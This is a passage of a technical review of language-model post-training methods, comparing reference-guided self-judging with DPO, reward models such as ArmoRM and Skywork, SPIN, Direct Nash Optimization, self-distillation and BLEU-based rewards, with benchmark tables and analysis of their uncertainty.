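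Given the judges' accuracy, the $2p-1$ rule implies that references should strengthen the training signal by about 23% for Llama-3-8B and 12% for Qwen-2.5-7B. In training, references increased DPO's gain over SFT by more than that, by 41% to 42% for Llama and 15% to 30% for Qwen. Llama's judging improved more with references, and so did its training results. This is weak evidence of a link, since there are only two models and the accuracy figures come from versions that had not trained on DeepSeek-V3's answers.

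### How certain the last step is

On Arena-Hard, the intervals for the two self-judges overlap for both models, but the differences could still be real. If these are 95% intervals with independent errors, the margin of error for the difference is about $\sqrt{2.6^2 + 2.8^2} = 3.8$ points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen. Llama's gain of 4.9 points is therefore probably more than noise, but Qwen's gain of 2.3 could easily be chance.

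The AlpacaEval intervals do not overlap, but they look too narrow. Shi and colleagues report ±0.7 points, whereas a 70% win rate over 805 yes-or-no verdicts has a 95% interval of about ±3.2 points. The reported intervals may be narrower because the length-controlled win rate averages a regression's predictions, which vary less between instructions than the verdicts do. With intervals of ±3.2, the difference between two models would be uncertain by about 4.5 points. The gains of 5.6 and 4.9 points are still slightly larger than that.

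All four differences favour the reference-guided judge, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern. However, the researchers report no repeated training runs, so the intervals omit variation between runs. They also chose the best value of $\beta$ for each DPO method. If they chose it by benchmark score, the DPO methods have a small advantage over SFT, but not over one another.

### The same fine-tuning with ArmoRM's labels

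After SFT on the references, the reference-guided self-judge and ArmoRM trained Llama about equally well. ArmoRM's model was 0.8 points ahead on AlpacaEval and 0.1 behind on Arena-Hard. (The ±0.7 interval for its Arena-Hard score is probably a misprint, since the others are all around ±2.) On Qwen, the self-judge's model was ahead by 3.2 points on AlpacaEval and 1.9 on Arena-Hard, but only the AlpacaEval difference is clear.

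References mattered more in this comparison for Llama than for Qwen. Without references, Llama's self-judge trailed ArmoRM by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and 4.8 on Arena-Hard, while Qwen's trailed by only 1.7 and 0.4.

ArmoRM may have had an advantage with Llama because it is built on Llama 3. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that results can get much worse when a reward model comes from a different family than the model it trains. A self-judge always comes from the same family. The finding comes from reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores new answers throughout training, so it may apply less strongly to a single round of DPO.

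### Why imitation beat ArmoRM from the starting model

SFT on the references also beat DPO applied to the starting model with ArmoRM's labels in three of four comparisons. SFT was clearly ahead on AlpacaEval, by 4.7 points for Llama and 16.2 for Qwen. On Arena-Hard, it was 1.8 points ahead for Llama and 2.1 behind for Qwen, and the intervals overlap in both cases.

A likely reason is that SFT trains on answers from DeepSeek-V3, while the starting model wrote every answer in the ArmoRM runs. If none of its five emails to the landlord suggests a time for the visit, the email labeled best will have that fault too. DeepSeek-V3's email does suggest a time, and SFT teaches the model to write one like it. This should help a weak starting model most, which fits Qwen's low initial AlpacaEval score of 14.4. SFT may also have taught both models a style that LLM judges score highly.

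On AlpacaEval, training on ArmoRM's preference labels helped almost as much after SFT as it did from the starting model. The gains were 18.0 and 18.2 points for Qwen, and 20.0 and 24.2 for Llama. The two kinds of training therefore seem to teach mostly different things, and a developer who has both references and a reward model has good reason to use both. On Arena-Hard, however, ArmoRM's labels raised Qwen's score by 35.2 points from the starting model but only 15.7 after SFT, so the two kinds of training must have fixed many of the same faults.

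No independent team appears to have repeated the whole procedure. In the closest comparison, *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 base models on 10,000 instructions with reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini. They compared SFT on these answers with GRPO using a reward model from 2025.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
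| Qwen2.5-3B | SFT on references | 22.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO with reward model | 22.4 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT on references | 30.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO with reward model | 32.8 | 53.5 |

Here the reward model did at least as well as SFT in all four comparisons, though two of the differences were under half a point. The references came from a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3, the reward model was better than ArmoRM, and GRPO kept sampling new answers as the model changed. Any of these could explain the different outcome, so imitation does not always do better than training with a reward model.

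### ArmoRM beside newer reward models

Shi and colleagues describe ArmoRM as a strong reward model, which was true when it came out in 2024. It ranked first on RewardBench, then the standard test of reward models, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that it was 24th by September 2025.

The gap is larger on harder tests. For most questions in RewardBench 2, a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing earns about 25%. RM-Bench tests whether an attractive style misleads the reward model, and JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs. The Skywork models in the table come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

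| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B, 2024) | 66.5 | 69.2 | 59.7 | 65.1 |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 (0.6B, 2025) | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 (8B, 2025) | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 78.1 |
| Skywork V2, built on Llama 3.1 (8B, 2025) | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.6 |

The smallest Skywork model has a higher average than ArmoRM with less than a tenth of the parameters. The best Skywork model in the table is the same size as ArmoRM and averages 20 points more. It still led the reward models that output a single score in the June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026). *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) and other recent work avoid using a reward model, but developers who want one can now download a far better model than ArmoRM.

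The improvement came mainly from data. Liu and colleagues trained their models on 26 million preference pairs, which they selected from 40 million using human annotators and LLM judges. A version trained on the full 40 million scores 96.0 on RM-Bench, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). Building such a reward model takes far more work than collecting 60,000 references, though downloading an existing one takes almost no effort.

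A reward model with a higher benchmark score does not guarantee a better model after training. Liu and colleagues found that once scores on the original RewardBench passed about 80%, further gains did not reliably carry over to other tests. Malik and colleagues warn against choosing a reward model on score alone, because the best choice depends on the model being trained. Jiang and colleagues used the Llama-based Skywork reward model in the last row of the table, and their Qwen models came from a different family.

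The comparison with ArmoRM shows that a reference-guided self-judge can match a good reward model from 2024. Comparing it with a current reward model would require labeling the same five answers per instruction with a Skywork model and training on the resulting pairs.

### References from GPT-4o-mini

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references written by GPT-4o-mini, which they consider weaker than DeepSeek-V3. They report no intervals for these runs.

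| Training | DeepSeek-V3 references: AlpacaEval | DeepSeek-V3 references: Arena-Hard | GPT-4o-mini references: AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini references: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| Reference-free self-judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| Reference-guided self-judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 58.3 |

Training with the reference-guided judge again produced the better model on both benchmarks. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the method itself helps, whichever model writes the references.

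However, the sizes of the gains from references are hard to explain. Adding references to the judge's prompt raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.8 points, or 11% of the total gain over supervised fine-tuning, and the Arena-Hard score by 16.6 points, or 94% of the total gain. With DeepSeek-V3's references, the share was 29% or 30% on both benchmarks.

The reference-free score of 41.7 on Arena-Hard is unusually low. Reference-free self-judging added only 1.0 point there, compared with 13.9 on AlpacaEval in the same comparison and between 11.6 and 16.3 in all four earlier comparisons. If it had added 12 points, the reference-free model would have scored about 53 and the references would have added about 5 points, much as they did with DeepSeek-V3. A bad training run or a poor choice of $\beta$ could produce such a low score. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 16.6-point gain should not count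 as evidence that weak references help more than strong ones.

The source of the references made a large difference to AlpacaEval scores. The entire procedure reached 44.4 with GPT-4o-mini's references, while SFT alone reached 53.9 with DeepSeek-V3's and ArmoRM reached 49.2 without any references. Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini's answers, and SFT on 10,000 of them brought Qwen2.5-7B to 30.0 on AlpacaEval. Shi and colleagues' Qwen model reached 48.8 with DeepSeek-V3's answers, but the two experiments differ in other ways too, including the amount of data. On Arena-Hard, the final Llama model scored almost the same with GPT-4o-mini's references (58.3) as with DeepSeek-V3's (58.7).

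### Gains by type of task

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the benchmark instructions into four types: coding and mathematics, information seeking, reasoning and planning, and creative tasks. They compared the models trained with and without references in the judge's prompt. References improved both Llama and Qwen substantially in coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, they improved Llama considerably but Qwen less.

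The result for coding and mathematics is consistent with how references help judges. An 8-billion-parameter model often cannot solve a difficult problem, so without a reference it cannot tell which of its five solutions is right. With a worked solution in the prompt, it can do much of the task by comparing its solutions with the reference. Krumdick and colleagues had found that correct references helped most on questions the judge could not answer. Early experiments with self-rewarding models used no references, and training did not improve the models' mathematics.

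Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more extensive post-training to use references well on creative tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through Meta's full post-training, while the Qwen model in the study had only been through SFT. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in architecture and training data. Qwen's weaker result would also fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that references can make a judge less accurate on brainstorming, where a good answer may differ greatly from the reference.

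In the main experiment, references raised scores less on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval for both models, although the breakdown suggests they should help more on Arena-Hard, which contains more coding and mathematics. The wide Arena-Hard intervals may explain this discrepancy, or the references may have improved short factual answers, which AlpacaEval rewards more.

### Learning from its own mistakes

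DPO adds to the gains from SFT even though both use the same 60,000 references, partly because the two methods train the model on different text.

SFT trains the model to continue text that DeepSeek-V3 wrote. After "The tap has been dripping since", it makes "Monday" more likely and the other days less likely. But the model's own email might begin "I wanted to mention a small problem with the kitchen" and reach the date three sentences later, after text that appears in no reference. SFT has less influence there. DPO's on-policy pairs are written by the model itself, so they cover such contexts and can make "Sunday" less likely.

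A small model also cannot reproduce everything a large one does. SFT trains it to imitate every sentence of the reference, including confident details that it lacks the knowledge to support. On a new instruction, it may write just as confidently and invent the details. The self-judge chooses among answers that the small model can already produce, and a reference-guided judge can reject answers that contain invented details.

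A stronger version of this argument is that practice teaches a model to recover from its mistakes. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that this applies to language models, because a model normally cannot delete a word once it has written it. An email that says "Sunday" stays wrong unless the model adds a correction. Training a model on its own answers more likely helps by making the mistake less frequent.

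### Whether judging is easier than writing

Recognising a good answer may also be easier for a model than writing one, just as checking a finished sudoku is much quicker than solving it. Computer scientists call this a generation-verification gap, and Swamy and colleagues argue that it explains why training with a reward model often works better than training directly on preference pairs.

A reward model learns from a set of preference pairs, so it cannot contain information about people's preferences that the pairs lack, and using it to score newly sampled answers adds no human judgments. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training with a reward model produces the same final model as training on the pairs directly. One of these conditions is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences.

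In practice the detour helped. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise posts and compared two uses of the same human preference pairs:

- **Direct training.** The model trained on the human-labelled pairs with DPO.
- **Training through a reward model.** A reward model first learned from the pairs. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO used the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest.

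Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same settings. GPT-4o picked summaries from the version with a reward model more often, and that version led by roughly 10 to 12 points across the amounts of preference data the researchers tried.

They then tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts the model summarised barely improved the result, so extra samples do not seem to help merely by making the optimisation easier. The benefit remained when all the preference pairs came from a single model, so the reward model did not need a wider range of data. Both versions had the same penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so the penalty could not explain the difference.

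Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for recognising a good summary. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only models that do well by this rule, a much smaller set than all possible models, while direct training has to learn how to write from the pairs themselves. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the language model were almost as good at picking its best summaries as reward models as large as the language model.

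If the explanation is right, the benefit should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. The researchers tested this in two ways. When the model had to write summaries of only two words, the version with a reward model gained at most about 1 point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To predict that score for any summary, a reward model would have to be able to reproduce the human-written one, so judging is no easier than writing. Here, the extra round of training with a reward model brought no improvement.

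Shi and colleagues' results agree with this argument. In the main experiment, reference-free self-judging added 11.6 to 16.3 points after SFT without any further outside answers. The same network wrote and judged the answers, so it must have been able to recognise answers better than those it usually wrote. Putting the reference in the prompt makes judging easier still without making writing any easier. The reward model in the ROUGE-L experiment had to rely on what it had memorised of the reference text, whereas Shi and colleagues' judge has the text in its prompt. The benefit should be largest where answers are hard to produce but easy to check against a reference, and the gains in coding and mathematics are consistent with that.

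The two studies also differ in other ways that make the comparison less close. Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of using identical preference pairs. Shi and colleagues compared SFT with SFT followed by a further round of training, so some of the gain could come from the additional training. Their judge's prompt also contains rules about accuracy and brevity that are not given in SFT, which add a little new information.

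In one control, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 2.1 to 4.5 and its Arena-Hard score fell from 8.9 to 7.8, so training the model on its own answers did very little without informative rewards. In another control, they increased the SFT data from 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The AlpacaEval score rose by 2.3 points and the Arena-Hard score fell by 1.2. More SFT data would therefore probably not have produced the gains of 16 to 21 points that Shi and colleagues obtained with DPO.

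A good judge may not be necessary for all of that gain. Shi and colleagues also ran DPO with labels based on ROUGE scores, and it beat SFT by 2 to 11 points, which suggests that even a crude ranking of the model's own answers can be useful. This result does not contradict the ROUGE-L experiment, because they computed the overlap directly and had an LLM judge score the finished model. A reference-free judge can reward answers that only seem right, a problem that *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) examines.

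### A copy of the model that reads the reference

If a model judges better with the reference in its prompt, it should also predict better text with that reference. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* applies this idea in a training method called on-policy self-distillation, in which one language model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives a problem and writes a solution. The teacher receives the problem and a reference solution, then computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's solution. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

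The teacher is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. Its prompt has instructions to understand the reasoning behind each step of the reference and to derive the same final answer in its own words. However, the teacher doesn't write a solution. It processes the student's solution under this prompt to produce the probabilities.

For a problem $x$ with reference solution $r$, the student writes $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. The loss is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities:

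$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is everything the student generated before token $t$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Take the problem in which a customer buys books for \$100, \$90 and \$90. Suppose the student has written "100 + 90 + 90 =" and gives "295" a probability of 60% and "280" a probability of 40%. The teacher has read a solution that ends in \$280, so it gives "280" a probability of 95% and "295" a probability of 5%. If we treat each number as one token, the divergence at this point is

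$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.40} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.60} \approx 0.70$$

At the earlier tokens, where the student copied the subtotals correctly, the two sets of probabilities would be nearly the same, so the loss would be close to zero. Training therefore concentrates on the token where the addition goes wrong.

A preference label is much less specific, because it does not mark which token in the rejected solution was the mistake. Self-distillation needs only one solution per problem, without pairs or a judge's verdict. Like reference-guided self-judging, it trains the model on its own text and uses the reference only to evaluate that text.

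Several papers from 2026 question how much of the benefit comes from the reference. A longer prompt with a worked example might change the teacher's style or make it reason more carefully, regardless of what the example contains. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) addresses this question directly, and *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a teacher that receives the same prompt as the student.

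*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) has the most detailed controls. The teacher receives the full solution, only the final answer, the solution to an unrelated problem, or nothing extra. In the last case, the teacher and student, which are copies of the same model, differ only in that the teacher evaluates the text in "thinking" mode and the student writes without it. If a teacher with an unrelated solution trained the student as well as one with the correct solution, the information in the reference could not be the cause of the student's improvement.

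The same control would be useful for preference labels, because RefEval differs from the reference-free prompt in both the reference and the directions for using it. One could train on labels from a judge given RefEval's directions and a reference for a different instruction. The results would show how much of the last 2 to 6 points depends on the reference's content.

Relying on a single complete solution is another concern. If a student begins a correct geometric proof and the reference uses algebra, the teacher may give the next geometric step a low probability, and training would then discourage a valid method. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that later methods always showed the teacher the whole reference, as earlier ones had, without justifying the practice. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) tries to make training less sensitive to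 which reference is used.

These methods were designed for reasoning problems with verified solutions. Their dependence on one reference could be a bigger problem in open-ended writing, where many answers can be equally good. For example, if the reference email offers evening times but the student offers to leave a key with a neighbour, the teacher could give the token "key" a low probability.

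## References as the preferred answer and as a similarity target

On-policy self-distillation needs a copy of the model to read the reference, and preference labelling needs a judge to read it. Two simpler methods don't require any model to read the reference. One uses the reference as the preferred answer in a preference pair and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The other samples answers from the model and rewards those whose text is closest to the reference.

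### SPIN, where the reference always wins

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced the first method as SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning. They wanted to get more out of an SFT dataset once further SFT on it had stopped helping. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model writes an answer to each instruction in the dataset.
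2. The reference output becomes the preferred answer and the model's own answer becomes the rejected one.
3. The model trains on these pairs, and the next round starts from the result.

For an instruction $x$ with reference output $y^*$ and the model's own answer $y'$, the loss in round $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^* \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

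This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The reference policy $\pi_t$ is the model that wrote the rejected answers, so it changes every round. In the landlord example, the four-sentence reference email would be preferred to whatever the model wrote, with no comparison of the two.

Chen and colleagues give an example with a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer notes a lack of current data and names buses as the traditional choice. The SFT model made up exact percentages, such as 55% for cars. After one round of SPIN, the model described the city's transport without percentages.

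Training should stop changing the model once its answers have the same distribution as the references. As in DPO, every log-ratio is zero at the start of a round. If the two distributions match, any change to the model shifts the average log-ratio equally for the references and the model's answers, so the average margin stays at zero. Because the loss curve is convex, spreading the margins out around zero can only raise the average loss, so the current model already has the lowest possible loss. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the distributions differ, the model can still improve for some value of $\lambda$.

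They also derive where each round ends, if the model can reach the minimum of the loss:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the references come from. Suppose only two emails are possible, one that offers times for the plumber's visit and one that does not. The references offer times 80% of the time and the model 20%. With $\lambda = 2$, the model's share rises to 50% after one round, then to 67% and 74%, and it approaches 80% without passing it. The proof concerns whole distributions, however. A real dataset usually has one reference per instruction, and a model can keep lowering the loss by memorising it.

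Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on 200,000 dialogues, and used 50,000 instructions from the same data. Over four rounds, the model's average on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32 and the last two about one point together. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10. Two more epochs of ordinary SFT added less than one point to the test average. After the second round, the model also beat one trained with DPO from the same SFT checkpoint on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

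These results were notable in early 2024, but the models and tests are now dated. SPIN was in effect distilling a stronger model, because its reference dialogues came from OpenAI's models, though the paper describes them as human data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of references limits the performance the method can reach.

### When the model's own answer is better

SPIN's rule gives wrong labels whenever the model writes a better answer than the reference. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) instead chooses the preferred answer by rating. Its practical procedure samples several answers from the model, adds one from GPT-4 as the reference, and has GPT-4 rate them all. It trains only on pairs with a large difference in rating, using a DPO-style loss, then repeats the cycle with the new model. Unlike SPIN, this requires an LLM judge, but any of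 the answers can be preferred, including the model's own.

The method is named for its goal, a Nash equilibrium, which here means a model that wins at least half the time against any rival. A reward model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so Rosset and colleagues define an answer's reward as its expected win rate against the current model's own answers. In practice, they replace these win rates with GPT-4's ratings. This procedure raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 7% to 33%.

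In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method and compared several ways of forming pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three rounds, with GPT-4o writing the references and rating the candidates. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4o.

| How the pairs are formed | Length-controlled | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
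| No training | 31.7 | 35.5 |
| Ratings decide, references included | 43.9 | 41.8 |
| Ratings decide, no references | 37.0 | 40.9 |
| Reference preferred, only if the ratings agree | 38.0 | 38.6 |
| Reference always preferred, as in SPIN | 35.2 | 42.0 |

Letting the ratings decide gave better length-controlled scores. One likely reason is that the model's answers caught up with the references in quality. In the first round, GPT-4o gave the model's answers an average of 3.28 out of 6 and its own 4.86. By the third round, the model's average was 0.26 points higher than GPT-4o's. By then, always preferring the reference would have produced many wrong labels.

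Without the length correction, however, SPIN's rule does as well as the full method. Oddly, the correction raised the score of the model with the longest answers, which averaged 5,324 characters, and lowered the scores of all the others. Tsai and colleagues caution that they did not validate the correction for answers this long. They trained each version once, in 2024, and used GPT-4o to write the references, rate answers, serve as the opponent and make the final judgments. Rosset and colleagues had found the same ranking of the pairing rules on another model, which makes the result more credible, but its size remains uncertain.

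### Learning to tell two authors apart

Even if the reference is always better than the model's own answer, pairing the two creates another problem, because the two writers have different habits. If DeepSeek-V3 opens most emails with "I hope you are well" and the small model rarely does, the greeting alone identifies the preferred answer. The small model can then lower its loss by making the greeting more likely, without learning to get the date right.

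Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much such a habit gives away. Suppose a feature that has nothing to do with quality appears in a share $p_c$ of the preferred author's answers and a share $p_r$ of the rejected author's. If the two authors write independently, someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

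$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the greeting appears in 70% of one author's emails and 20% of the other's, the greeting alone predicts the label with 75% accuracy. Collecting more pairs from the same two authors does not reduce that accuracy. An average across tasks can also hide the gap. If one author uses more bullet points than the other in advice but fewer in letters, the two might show no difference overall, yet bullet points would still predict the label within each kind of task.

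Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset with answers from many models and labels from an LLM judge. They then made versions in which every pair of answers came from the same two models of one family, and the larger model's answer was always preferred. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on the original data raised its average on four tests by 4.80 points, while training on the two-model datasets changed it by −0.14 points on average. Part of this gap could come from removing the judge. But drawing answers from more models, still without a judge, recovered some of the loss for most of the models they trained, so the number of models supplying answers matters too.

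The model under training wrote neither answer in those pairs. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested pairs in which a stronger model's answer was preferred and the trained model's own answer was rejected. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on safety prompts, then measured how often each gave a clearly harmful answer to 100 harmful requests. Models were least safe when the preferred answer came from GPT-4o or a larger open model, or was chosen by humans, and safest when the model under training wrote both answers and a reward model chose between them.

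Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the models learning superficial markers of authorship instead of what makes an answer safe. When GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but it declined slowly when the model had written both answers. A simple linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own by a wide margin.

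The choice of pairs made almost no difference on general tests. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, averaged 0.63 with every dataset. But these tests mainly measured knowledge and common sense, which this kind of training hardly affects, so they could not show whether the models had learned to write better answers.

SPIN partly corrects this problem because the model being trained writes new rejected answers each round. Once the model has learned to use the greeting, the greeting no longer distinguishes chosen from rejected answers, and the next round trains the model on other differences. A fixed dataset lacks this correction. Shi and colleagues' pairs largely avoid the problem because the same model writes both answers and the reference only helps the judge choose between them.

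Developers still use pairs in which the winner is decided by which model wrote it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes preference data in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers. The team mixed these pairs with others labelled by GPT models. Because the larger model wrote longer answers, the team also filtered the chat data to limit the length difference to 100 tokens. This reduces one surface cue but leaves others, such as greetings and formatting.

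The argument for using references as preferred answers is that they are good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and less on that of the rejected ones. For a weak model, a much better answer may be worth using despite the surface cues that come with it. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite choice for safety. The developers compared human-written refusals with refusals the model wrote under a special system prompt, and adopted the model's own as the preferred answers. This fits Wang and colleagues' results.

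### Measuring closeness to a reference

The second method keeps both answers on-policy and replaces the judge with a formula. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how much of an answer's wording also appears in the reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of the answer's $n$-word phrases that the reference contains, $c$ the answer's length and $r$ the reference's length. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\big)\cdot\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\Big)$$

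The first factor penalises answers shorter than the reference. The second is the geometric mean of the shares of matching phrases, usually for phrases of one to four words. If there are several references, a phrase can match any of them.

ROUGE looks in the other direction and measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts two-word phrases. For example, suppose the reference is "The tap has been dripping since Monday", and the model writes two versions:

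| | "The tap has been dripping since Sunday" | "Since Monday the kitchen tap has leaked" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Shared two-word phrases | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| BLEU, phrases of up to two words | $\sqrt{6/7 \times 5/6} \approx 0.85$ | $\sqrt{5/7 \times 2/6} \approx 0.49$ |
| Average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

All three sentences have seven words, so there is no length penalty, and the shares are the same in both directions. The sentence with the wrong day scores clearly higher on both metrics. With phrases of up to four words, the correct sentence would have a BLEU score of zero, because it shares no three-word phrase with the reference. Implementations often add a small correction to avoid such zeros.

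BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on its context. For each token in the reference, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the answer, and its recall is the average of these similarities:

$$R_{\text{BERT}}(y, y^*) = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{w^* \in y^*}\max_{w \in y}\; w^\top w^*$$

Suppose identical words have a similarity of 1, "dripping" and "leaked" 0.8, "been" and "has" 0.7, and "Monday" and "Sunday" 0.9. The correct sentence then scores 6.5/7, or 0.93, and the wrong one 6.9/7, or 0.99. BERTScore gives credit for "leaked", but the wrong day lowers the score very little because days of the week also appear in similar contexts.

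### BLEU as a reward

Despite these weaknesses, BLEU scores match human preferences surprisingly often. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BLEUBERI* on about 900 pairs of answers for which Chatbot Arena users had preferred one answer. They collected references from several language models and took the answer with the higher BLEU score as the predicted preference.

| Method | Agreement with people |
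|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. Choosing the longer answer is right almost two-thirds of the time, so improvement over that rule is a fairer measure. BLEU improves on it by 9.1 points, and the reward models improve on it by 11.6 and 12.5 points.

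Wrong facts and missing parts often change an answer's wording, which BLEU can detect. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The answer that people preferred has the same language headings and the same figure of 6.1 billion as the reference, while the other answer gives different figures.

The references have to suit the metric. A single reference from a strong model such as GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, but one from a tiny Qwen model gave 60.9%, which is below the length rule. Gemini-2.5-Pro's references reached only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with. Most of a long reference has no counterpart in either answer, which makes the two answers harder to tell apart. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where the same result can be written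 in many ways.

Chang and colleagues then trained models using GRPO with BLEU as the reward. From a pool of 50,000 instructions, mostly writing tasks, they chose the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote just under half of the pool's references, and language models wrote the rest. For comparison, they also trained models on the same instructions using SFT and using GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four benchmarks, including MT-Bench and two versions of Arena-Hard. The table gives the averages.

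| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one epoch | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came within 1.3 points of the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, fell 2.4 points short on Qwen2.5-3B and was slightly ahead on Llama. With equal numbers of training steps, SFT beat BLEU by 1.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.9 on Qwen2.5-3B, and the two were level on Llama. BLEU appears ahead of SFT on both Qwen models when they are compared by epoch, but one epoch of GRPO takes about eight times as many steps as one epoch of SFT. BLEU is a usable substitute for a reward model in this setting, but these scores give little reason to prefer it to longer SFT on the same references.

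BLEU's results also depended on the choice of instructions. In smaller runs with 1,000 instructions, the larger Qwen model averaged 45.3 when trained on the hardest instructions, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest, which was below its score before training. Finding the hardest instructions requires obtaining references for the whole pool first. In similar runs with Gemini's long references, the model reached only 34.6, hardly better than with no training.

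BLEU may have an advantage in factual accuracy. Chang and colleagues extracted factual claims from the larger Qwen model's answers and checked them against web searches. Their scale rewards answers for having enough claims as well as correct ones. On one set of long factual questions, the BLEU version scored 89.0, the reward-model version 87.0 and the one-epoch SFT version 81.6. On history questions, they scored 54.2, 50.5 and 51.4 respectively. On a third set, with shorter answers, BLEU and the reward model tied. The check does not measure whether the claims answer the question.

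Two annotators also compared answers to 120 instructions from the BLEU and reward-model versions of the larger Qwen model. They did not know which version had written each answer, and the researchers had removed tell-tale openings such as "Certainly!". One annotator rated the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that people find the two versions equally good.

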